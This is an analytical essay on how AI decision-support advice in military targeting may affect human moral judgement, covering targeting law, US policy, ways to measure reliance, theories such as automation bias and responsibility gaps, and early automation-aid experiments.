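# AI Advice in Decisions to Use Lethal Force: Does It Shape Human Moral Judgement?

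## How AI enters a decision to use lethal force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people decide whom and what to attack. The software may draw a labelled box around a figure in a drone's video, sort thousands of possible targets by priority, or propose a course of action in ordinary sentences. A person still decides whether to fire, so such software is usually called a decision-support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets itself. Armed forces use decision support partly because modern surveillance produces more data than any staff can read. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that some militaries, including Britain's and Japan's, struggle to recruit and keep personnel.

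People disagree about how AI advice affects the moral side of the decision. Optimists expect fewer mistakes and so fewer wrongful deaths. Critics expect people to defer to the machine when it errs, or to use its involvement to feel less responsible. People may also mostly disregard the advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed participants simulated battlefield scenes with and without AI labels, and found no significant difference in their choices to shoot or hold fire in fairly simple situations. Judging between these views requires knowing where the AI enters the decision and how a researcher can tell whether it influenced anyone.

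### From detection to strike

Procedures differ between forces and between kinds of attack. Planners may spend months on a bunker, while a soldier at a checkpoint goes through the whole process in a second or two. The US military's latest public targeting manual, from 2018, lists six steps for targets that appear without warning: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not released it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. An invented case shows what people do during these steps.

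A surveillance drone circles over a village where an armed group operates, and its camera shows a man getting out of a pickup truck with something long on his shoulder. The first step is detection, in which a person or program notices something that needs a closer look. The second is identification, in which the analyst watching the feed works out whether the object is a rocket launcher or a tripod, and whether the man belongs to the armed group or a television crew. If she concludes that he is a fighter with a launcher, the legal assessment begins, often with advice from a military lawyer. A woman entered a house twenty metres from the truck ten minutes ago, so those assessing the strike must estimate how many people are inside, what a missile would do to them, and whether destroying one launcher would justify that harm. A commander with the authority to decide then approves or rejects the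 strike, waits for the man to move, or asks for a smaller weapon. If the strike is approved, the crew checks once more for anyone who has walked into the frame, then fires. Afterwards, someone assesses what the missile hit.

Labels on a video feed enter early in this sequence, at detection and identification. Vision AI, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe it, detects, tracks and labels items on a screen, and it can classify only the kinds of object in its digital library. If the developers never included tripods, a tripod may get no label, or the label of something it resembles. The categories can also be very broad. "Person" or "vehicle" shows the analyst where to look but gives her little information about whom she may lawfully attack, while "weapon" gives her a good deal more.

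Ranked target lists influence the decision before the drone arrives. Software combines phone records, movements, past sightings and whatever else the force collects, and scores each person or building by estimated resemblance to known fighters or military sites. Analysts start with the highest scores, but the man at the top may be there without anyone having seen him do anything. The list also affects whom analysts consider, because they can strike out an entry they doubt but nothing prompts them to think about the people the software left off.

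Recommendations in words tend to come later, around when the lawyer and the commander confer. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such American project. In the village, a recommendation might read "Strike now with the smaller missile, two civilian deaths expected." That line contains an observation, a forecast and a verdict, and a commander in a hurry may accept all three together.

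Bode distinguishes three uses of decision support. Descriptive uses collect and present data, predictive uses find patterns and estimate probabilities, and prescriptive uses advise on a course of action. Labels, lists and recommendations correspond only roughly to these uses, since even a label is a prediction about what an image shows.

How much influence the software has depends partly on its design. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Peter Layton argues that designers can and must choose how much weight to give the human and the machine. He also expects such systems to favour whatever can be counted. A display can show expected deaths, but it can show a launcher's value to a particular battle only if someone invents a number for it.

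### The rules, and two kinds of judgement

Much of the law on attacks is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law. Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Military ethicists often call it discrimination, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that it is primarily a permission for soldiers to deliberately kill enemy combatants, which on the traditional view is not morally wrong. The rule can be hard to apply because civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose protection while doing so. In case of doubt, the treaty requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian.

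The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee when deciding, so a strike may have been unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody, or lawful even if the result was terrible. There is no official formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so two conscientious commanders with the same estimate of deaths can reach opposite conclusions.

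Rules of engagement are a military force's orders on when its members may fire. They may be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding troops to fire at an armed man until he shows hostile intent, but they cannot authorise what the law prohibits. American forces commonly also require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. Reasonable certainty has no fixed percentage, but it means more than a best guess.

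Some of these questions are factual and some are ethical. Whether the object is a launcher or a tripod is a factual question that someone could answer by walking up to the truck. Inspecting the site would not settle whether the expected harm to the family is acceptable, because that is an ethical question. The difference is easy to miss because both judgements lead to the same act. An analyst with sound values may help to kill a cameraman because she mistook his tripod for a launcher, and a commander who knows every fact may still approve a strike that he ought to refuse. Deciding whether someone is a "combatant" involves both kinds of judgement, since a man correctly identified as carrying a rifle may be a farmer guarding his animals and not a lawful target.

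Suppose participants in an experiment choose whether to shoot, and more of them shoot when a label reads "weapon". The label may have changed what they believed was on the screen without changing their moral standards, or it may have made them more willing to shoot without making them any surer of what they saw. Counting shots cannot distinguish these explanations. To do so, the experimenter has to either ask participants what they thought they saw or hold the facts fixed and vary only the moral choice.

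### What policy asks of the human

Discussions of military AI usually describe a person as in, on or off the loop. In Bode's account, an operator in the loop authorises the release of force. An operator on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. With the operator off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement, and counts as an autonomous weapon. Decision support is in the loop by definition. Bode doubts that this guarantees much, because a person who enters only at the end of a long chain of data processing may appear to be in control but have little effect on the decision.

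The boundary with autonomous weapons is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy forum, complains that people routinely confuse the categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would make the ranked list part of the weapon.

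The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets more concrete duties. The operator's interface must be readily understandable to trained people, give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

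The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, although many people believe it does, as a commentary in War on the Rocks stresses. The commentary argues for dropping terms like "human in the loop", because they suggest continuous oversight, which people do not have even over existing conventional weapons. It places the emphasis instead on accountable human judgement before anyone deploys the weapon. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only labels or ranks, and has no part in controlling a weapon, therefore seems to fall outside it, even though its output may lead directly to a strike.

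The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text appears to be public. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NDTV quotes the unreleased targeting doctrine of April as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law. A Pentagon official insisted to Bloomberg that a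 human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Campaigners want a stronger safeguard, which they call meaningful human control. No treaty defines the phrase, but most definitions require a person to understand what the weapon is likely to hit and in what circumstances, to have the time and means to stop it, and to be accountable for the result. Meaningful control is supposed to set a minimum for human involvement, whereas "appropriate" judgement can shrink to very little when a weapon has to react faster than people can. A commander who approves recommendations faster than anyone could question them would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, but would arguably not be exercising meaningful control.

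Allies have not agreed on one policy formulation either. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, counts three among Australia's coalition partners. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems.

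### How researchers measure influence

All these policies are based on the assumption that the person's judgement affects the decision. Researchers have two main ways to test this.

In one design, participants decide, receive advice and decide again. If they are choosing between two options, the natural measure is the reversal rate, which is how often people change their initial decision when the adviser disagrees with it. Suppose a participant makes 200 decisions, the AI disagrees with 40 of them, and she changes her mind in 10 of those 40. The reversal rate is 25 per cent. Over all 200 decisions the figure would be 5 per cent, so studies that seem to conflict may be using different denominators. People also sometimes change their minds without advice when they decide again, and a careful experimenter measures how often.

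For answers on a scale, such as the number of civilians in a building, psychologists use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst first estimates that 10 people are in a house, the software estimates 20, and she settles on 13. She has moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, so its weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her initial estimate. It falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if she overshoots it. Group averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe people who all split the difference, or a group in which half ignore the software and half adopt its estimate.

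Asking people for a judgement both before and after they see the AI's advice can distort the second answer. They may defend their first answer, or take the second question as a hint that it was wrong. In the field, the AI's label is often on the screen from the start, so there is no earlier judgement made without it to use as a comparison.

The other design avoids this by comparing groups, or the same people on different cases, with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice. If accuracy were 85 per cent with correct advice, 50 per cent with incorrect advice and 70 per cent with none, both kinds of advice would clearly have influenced people. Whether the software helped overall would depend on how often it was right. If it were right in 80 per cent of cases, people using it would average 78 per cent (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50), which is better than working alone. If it were right only half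 the time, they would average 67.5 per cent, which is worse. Researchers can infer little about a system that is mostly right from an experiment alone if it shows mostly wrong advice to see how people cope with it.

### When changing one's mind is the right response

We need to know how good an AI adviser is before we can safely interpret a high reversal rate as gullibility or a low one as independence.

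Take a two-way choice, launcher or tripod. The analyst is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that she is right and the AI wrong is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). So, given a disagreement, she is right with probability

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The table assumes an analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time. It also gives the chance that the two are right when they agree, which is pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

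| Accuracy of the AI (q) | Analyst right, if they disagree | Both right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

If the AI guesses at random, the analyst is still right 70 per cent of the time when it disagrees with her, so changing her answer is a mistake. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, her chance of being right when they disagree falls to about 37 per cent, and she should change her answer. Following the random advice would be over-reliance, which means following advice when one's own judgement, or other evidence, was the better guide. Keeping her answer when the more accurate AI disagrees would be under-reliance, which means disregarding advice that would have improved the decision. If participants in an experiment often reverse their answers after random advice,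 they are making mistakes, provided that they had no reason to think the advice was good. The same reversals would show good judgement if the advice were accurate.

People's accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose the analyst is right 95 per cent of the time on clear footage and 55 per cent on blurred footage, while the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on both. When they disagree about clear footage, she is right about 83 per cent of the time and should keep her answer. When they disagree about blurred footage, she is right only about 23 per cent of the time and should accept the AI's. If half the footage is clear, this policy makes her right in 87.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for her alone and 80 per cent for the AI. Someone who uses advice sensibly will therefore change her answer rarely when she can see well and often when she can't, so a result from clear images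 can't be assumed to hold for blurred ones.

The same logic applies to the estimate of people in the house. If neither the analyst nor the software consistently overestimates or underestimates, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is her error variance (the average of her squared errors) divided by the sum of both variances. If they are equally precise, that weight is 0.5. Her weight of 0.3 would be about right if the software's typical error were 1.5 times hers.

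The weakest assumption here is that the person and the program make errors independently. Looking at the same grainy footage, both may mistake the same tripod for a launcher. Shared errors do not change the rule that the more accurate party should prevail in a two-way disagreement, but they make agreement less reassuring. With accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8 and independent errors, both are wrong in 6 per cent of all cases, and when they agree they are right 90 per cent of the time. If both are wrong in 15 per cent of cases instead, that 90 per cent falls to 81. The software's flags are also less reliable when few people are armed. If 50 of 1,000 people on a road carry weapons, and the software is right about 90 per cent of the time for both armed and unarmed people, it will flag about 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly.

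An AI's label can be more likely to be correct than an analyst's own and still be too uncertain to justify firing. Suppose an analyst who is right 70% of the time thinks an object is a tripod, and an AI that is right 80% of the time labels it a launcher. Accepting the AI's label is the better bet, but the object will still be a tripod about 37 times in 100, which is far from reasonable certainty. If she accepts the label but holds fire, a study that recorded only whether she fired would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the advice.

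This arithmetic does not settle whether two civilian deaths are too many. Suppose the commander accepts the software's account of the launcher, the house and the number of people in it, but thinks the strike it recommends is excessive. There is no value of q to put into the formula, because no one has a set of correct answers against which to score the software's moral judgements. A panel of military lawyers could supply a standard, but the score would then measure agreement with those lawyers.

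Researchers can still measure the influence of advice. They can count how often people reverse a moral verdict after receiving it, or ask people before and after the advice how many deaths they would accept, and calculate how much weight they gave it. They can also present everyone with identical facts but advise half the participants to strike and the other half to hold fire. If the two groups' verdicts then differ, the advice influenced them, and if the case has a right answer, it moved some participants away from that answer. But it would be hard to show that any one participant relied too much on the advice, because philosophers disagree about when a person may reasonably defer to someone else on a moral question.

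## What theorists expect AI advice to do to moral judgement

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers were debating machines and the ethics of killing well before anyone showed trainee officers advice labelled as coming from AI. Many of them wrote about autonomous weapons, so some of their arguments need adjusting before they apply to AI that only advises a person.

### The optimists' case

The optimists' case comes down to four claims:

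- Software will help people identify what they are looking at.
- It will do the searching and sorting faster, which leaves people more time to deliberate.
- Its output will not vary with fear, anger or fatigue.
- It will warn people who are about to do something unlawful.

If all four are true, armed forces that use such software should kill fewer people by mistake and commit fewer crimes.

Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy argues in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* (2024) that software that recognises objects could warn of civilians running into the target area, pick out a protected symbol such as a red cross, or show that an estimate of civilian harm is out of date. Many of the uses she lists come long before or after a decision to fire, so they don't depend on anyone trusting a label under pressure. For instance, planners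 could map which hospitals depend on which power station, and investigators could study past strikes to learn which precautions worked. Some of her examples come from *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report by CNA, an American defence research organisation. The report draws on several thousand real incidents to explain how civilians are harmed, then looks for points where AI could help. That is a better foundation than most proposals have, although knowing how harm occurs doesn't show that software would prevent it. Greipl also complains that governments have so far preferred to pay for faster and more precise targeting.

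Her complaint bears on the claim about time. Suppose software identifies the launcher in the village in one minute instead of four. The commander could spend the other three minutes waiting for the woman to leave the house, or he could strike three minutes sooner and move on to the next target. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, note that advocates often promote AI on the principle that faster war is better war. The optimists can answer that a force which keeps up with the pace of fighting is more likely to stay within the law, but the commander can't use the same three minutes both to wait and to strike sooner. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, writing as advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, sensibly examine reduced civilian harm and faster tempo as separate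 claims.

The best-known advocate of the claim about fear is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009), a blog post relaying an MSNBC story, reports his view that robots may respond better than humans on the battlefield because they do not panic and, with no life to protect, need not shoot first. Arkin was talking about autonomous weapons, the subject of his paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. With decision support, a person still makes the decision and is as frightened or tired as before. She benefits only if she trusts the AI's advice over her own alarm, so the optimists' argument depends on some of the deference that pessimists fear.

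It is also doubtful that removing emotion makes killing more ethical. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, points out that colonial wars and genocides often involved people who classified their victims by type and killed them dispassionately, through systems that spread responsibility among many people. Removing emotion might keep soldiers from shooting too soon out of fear, but it would also remove the horror that can make them refuse to shoot.

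Arkin's most concrete proposal is to warn the operator. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built a prototype that restricts a robot's use of lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. It stores each rule in formal logic, with a plain-language description and a marker showing whether the rule applies to the current mission. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, uses the descriptions to tell the operator which rule an action might break. A message would also go to military lawyers for later review. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that this would "hopefully" discourage illegal engagements. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use any part of the system.

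An adviser like this could work without a robot. It would warn a commander about to approve a strike that, for example, the target was inside a zone where his orders forbid fire. The method works well for flat prohibitions but badly for proportionality, which would require someone to define in logic how much harm is excessive. The warnings also depend on accurate input. If the vision software has labelled a tripod as a launcher, the adviser may find no rule against destroying it.

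### Precision and distinction

Optimists often infer that more precise attacks will be more discriminating. Precision is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, while distinction concerns whether a soldier may attack the target. Dobos and colleagues say that precision is not the same as distinction but obviously enables it. That seems right when a soldier knows whom he may attack, because he still needs a weapon that hits that person and spares the people nearby. But if he has mistaken a cameraman for a fighter, a more precise weapon makes him more likely to kill the cameraman.

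An example with invented numbers shows how much civilian deaths depend on correct identification. A force makes 100 strikes. Ten of them kill a civilian mistaken for a fighter, and each strike also kills one bystander on average, so 110 civilians die. A more precise weapon then cuts bystander deaths to one for every five strikes. The total falls to 30, including the same ten deaths from mistaken identity. Lower expected harm also means that more proposed strikes pass the proportionality test. If the force then makes 400 strikes with the same rate of mistaken identity, it kills 40 people by mistake and 80 bystanders, 120 in all.

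Better identification would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, so the optimists need to establish that claim separately, and accurate weapon detection supports only part of it. Correctly identifying a rifle does not settle whether its owner is a lawful target, as the example of the farmer showed. Giordano and Annett (2026) warn in *Controlling Command* that an illusion of precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement.

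### Automation bias and moral buffering

Pessimists have several distinct worries. For example, someone can trust a machine too much and still feel fully responsible for what she does, or feel less responsible without changing any of her decisions.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Dobos and colleagues attribute it partly to people's tendency to avoid mental effort, which a ready-made answer reduces. The bias can lead to errors of commission, as when an analyst recommends a strike on the tripod because of its label, despite what she can see. It can also lead to errors of omission, as when she fails to call off a strike because the software drew no box around a child by the wall.

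The best reply is that people are often right to follow a machine, as the arithmetic on disagreement showed. A critic who alleges bias has to show that people follow the machine further than its record justifies, or that they ignore good evidence against it. People may also resist the bias if they expect to answer for their work. In one experiment with automated aids, done before modern AI, participants who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds.

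In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings argued that a computer interface can act as a moral buffer, letting people distance themselves ethically from what they do through it and feel less guilt and responsibility. Her example outside war is APACHE, a hospital program that helps doctors judge when further treatment is futile. A doctor using it might come to think that the computer had decided to turn off life support. Cummings thought the risk was greatest for educated officers with authority over a strike, because they can't say they were only following orders but can say they followed the software. She also worried about small features of a display, such as the cheerful cartoon dog that served as the help feature in one missile-planning program. She suspected that it made planning a lethal mission feel like a game.

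Cummings presented all this as a possibility and did not measure it. Her evidence comes mostly from related subjects. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent refused to continue when that person was in sight, compared with 35 per cent when he was out of contact. (In Milgram's own account, the 70 per cent comes from a version where participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60 per cent refused.) The experiments show that remoteness from a victim matters, but they did not test whether a machine's recommendation adds to the effect, and a drone crew watching a screen is remote with or without AI. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible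 for computer error, but the students were not judging their own responsibility for a killing.

The way institutions assign blame may also limit buffering. Elish (2019) calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because after an accident people tend to blame the nearest human, even one with little control over what happened. An officer who expects to be blamed has good reason to check the software's work, although he may still feel less guilt in private. Less guilt might even be a benefit. *A Taste of Armageddon* discusses whether autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting psychological damage that can follow from taking part in killing. If advice eased a soldier's guilt without making her less careful, that relief alone would be a weak reason to object to it.

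### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine contributed to it. Unlike buffering, it does not depend on what anyone feels. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that nobody can predict the behaviour of machines that keep learning. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no human can be blamed. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did, and senseless to blame the weapon.

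Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one gap out of four. If the analyst and commander kill the cameraman on the software's advice, the four would look like this:

- In a culpability gap, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because nobody could have predicted that the software would mislabel that tripod.
- In a moral accountability gap, the commander can't explain his own decision, because he doesn't know why the software ranked the man so highly.
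- In a public accountability gap, the man's family and the country's parliament can't get an explanation, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the workings secret.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use the software are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

Only the active responsibility gap is directly about how people behave before a strike. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci connect it to soldiers who know they must obey international law but lack the training to use a new system lawfully, or the strength to do so under pressure from superiors. They also argue that culpability affects behaviour, because the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less incentive they have to be careful.

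The claim that soldiers will become careless is a psychological prediction, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a responsibility gap. A soldier may take care because she doesn't want to kill a child, or because her own side's troops are nearby. She may also not know that a philosopher would excuse her. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose reply Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as was feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions with AI would be. They are right, but their point supports setting standards, and the prediction about soldiers still needs evidence.

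Matthias's argument also applies less to decision support than to autonomous weapons, because a person still controls the shot, though she may lack knowledge. According to DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use, and AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected. Investigators have never had such a record of a frightened officer's thoughts. These records could reduce the gaps in accountability if someone reads them and the software's reasons are intelligible. Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque medical AI, suggest that people can also close a gap by voluntarily taking responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. Armed forces already expect something similar of a ship's captain.

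### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the slowest of these mechanisms. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, begins with Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance, until she can judge what honesty requires in new situations. Restraint in the use of force takes practice too. Automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills, and Vallor fears that automated warfare could do the same to soldiers' moral skills, even where a human supervises the machine. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue* she adds that soldiers could lose these skills whether or not the machines reduce casualties. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, repeats the warning and calls the threat tangible.

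How much practice in moral judgement the software takes away depends on its job. Software that recommends a strike relieves the commander of weighing lives against military advantage, which is plainly moral work, whereas software that labels an object "launcher" relieves the analyst of a factual task. Vallor would probably say that labelling takes away moral practice too, because she considers perceiving what a situation demands to be part of practical wisdom.

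Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question, though, and says the answer depends on the context of use. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks, and an analyst who no longer has to search hours of footage of empty road could likewise give more thought to doubtful cases. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), Vallor allows for such moral upskilling, but thinks that market and cultural forces are not currently aligned to produce it. Soldiers can also practise difficult decisions in training with the software switched off. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues instead that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what military institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right character. If he is right, tests of individual soldiers could miss it.

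### Crisis decisions

The political scientist James Johnson worries more about AI advice to headquarters than about AI advice to gunners. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025), he argues that decision support in strategic decisions speeds up events and threatens human moral agency through automation bias, over-reliance and anthropomorphism, which means treating the software as if it had a mind. Cummings had already noticed anthropomorphism in airline pilots, who ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" Johnson concludes that such systems are active participants in decisions rather than passive tools. He called this the "AI commander" problem in an earlier article.

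Johnson's thesis about an AI commander doesn't specify how much influence the software would have compared with a persuasive general. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed behavioural research and suggested that AI advisers might not yet corrupt people more than human advisers do. They worried more about people who delegate a task to a machine and let it do the unethical part. They wrote before conversational chatbots were in wide use, so their comparison of AI and human advisers may no longer hold. Johnson thinks safeguards can help, and proposes mandatory ways to override the software, systems that keep users' trust in line with its reliability, and training for particular contexts.

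### The possibility that people ignore the advice

Dobos and colleagues object that optimists and pessimists both assume people will heed the advice. They raised this objection after the Australian experiment in which AI labels made no detectable difference, and they offer three reasons why people might disregard a label. People trust their own senses over second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. They also prefer familiar methods to new ones, even when they accept that the new ones work. Finally, the experimenters had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore all the labels.

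If people gave the labels little weight because they were warned of errors, then people who receive no warning, or who learn exactly how accurate the software is, should pay more attention to the labels. If the labels were unfamiliar, they should gain influence as soldiers get used to them. If people trusted their own eyes instead, that trust should weaken when the picture is poor. It would also do little to help them resist a recommendation about proportionality, because nobody can tell by looking whether two deaths are excessive.

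The objection is strongest against the optimists and automation bias, since advice that nobody follows cannot improve or worsen a decision. Buffering is harder to dismiss, because a commander who had already decided to strike and then received the same recommendation from the software might feel less responsible, even though the advice had not changed the decision.

### What each position predicts

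The table compares decisions made with advice to decisions made without any. Several entries are inferences, because the theorists rarely stated their predictions in a testable form.

| Position | Correct advice | Incorrect advice | Felt responsibility | Skill over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Better decisions | Little harm, because people catch most errors | Unchanged, or stronger with warnings and records | Maintained or improved |
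| Automation bias | Better decisions | Worse decisions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Moral buffering | Possibly less care | Possibly less care | Weaker | No clear prediction |
| Responsibility gap | Less care, if people expect to escape blame | Less care, so more errors get through | Weaker, if people believe they are not to blame | No clear prediction |
| Moral deskilling | Little change at first | Little change at first, worse later | No clear prediction | Declines |
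| No effect | No change | No change | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged |

Johnson's argument predicts the same pattern as automation bias, and a stronger one in a crisis. Optimism and automation bias both predict that correct advice will improve decisions, so telling them apart requires testing incorrect advice. Even then, an optimist could accept that incorrect advice does some harm if the software were rarely wrong. An experiment that records only decisions would also miss buffering if people felt less responsible but made the same choices.

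In a single laboratory session, researchers can compare decisions under the three conditions and ask participants how responsible they feel. But they can't learn whether guilt returns a month later, whether officers become careless after years of seeing colleagues escape blame, or whether a force uses the time it saves to deliberate or to strike more often. Deskilling and upskilling need the longest study, because researchers would have to train two groups for months, one with the software and one without, and then test both on hard cases with the software switched off.

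## Experiments with automated aids before modern AI

The terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" both come from experiments that predate today's AI. In the 1990s, psychologists studying airline cockpits worried that pilots would trust their computers too much. Forecasting researchers had the opposite worry, because people kept choosing human forecasts over more accurate statistical ones. Military researchers tested devices that help soldiers tell friend from foe and found that people sometimes trusted them too much and sometimes too little.

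### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid, a program that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that conflicted with the instruments on another six.

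| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid therefore made omission errors on about 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also made commission errors on about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right. On these figures, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 points, on average, when it was silent or wrong. An aid that was right less than about 80 per cent of the time would have left students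 worse off than no aid, if they had relied on it as heavily.

The students knew that the instruments were never wrong, so following the aid's wrong instructions was clearly over-reliance. Students with the aid did no better at the joystick task, which weakens the defence that they sensibly accepted a few errors to save attention for flying. On average, they guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. They over-relied on the aid even though they underrated its accuracy, which is a good reason to be wary of predicting reliance from what people say about a machine.

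Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This gives some support to the worry that people take less care when a machine seems to share the job. But the sample was only 39 students, and the questions were about who was monitoring the gauges. Skitka did not ask about guilt, and the task gave the students no reason to feel it.

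A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Some were free to check the aid's instructions, some were ordered to check them, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither a partner, nor the order to check, nor the word on the screen made a significant difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but nothing reduced omissions. That may be because an instruction gives people something to check. In the village, a label reading "launcher" could prompt a well-trained analyst to look again at the object, but if the aid failed to draw a box around a child, she would have no such prompt.

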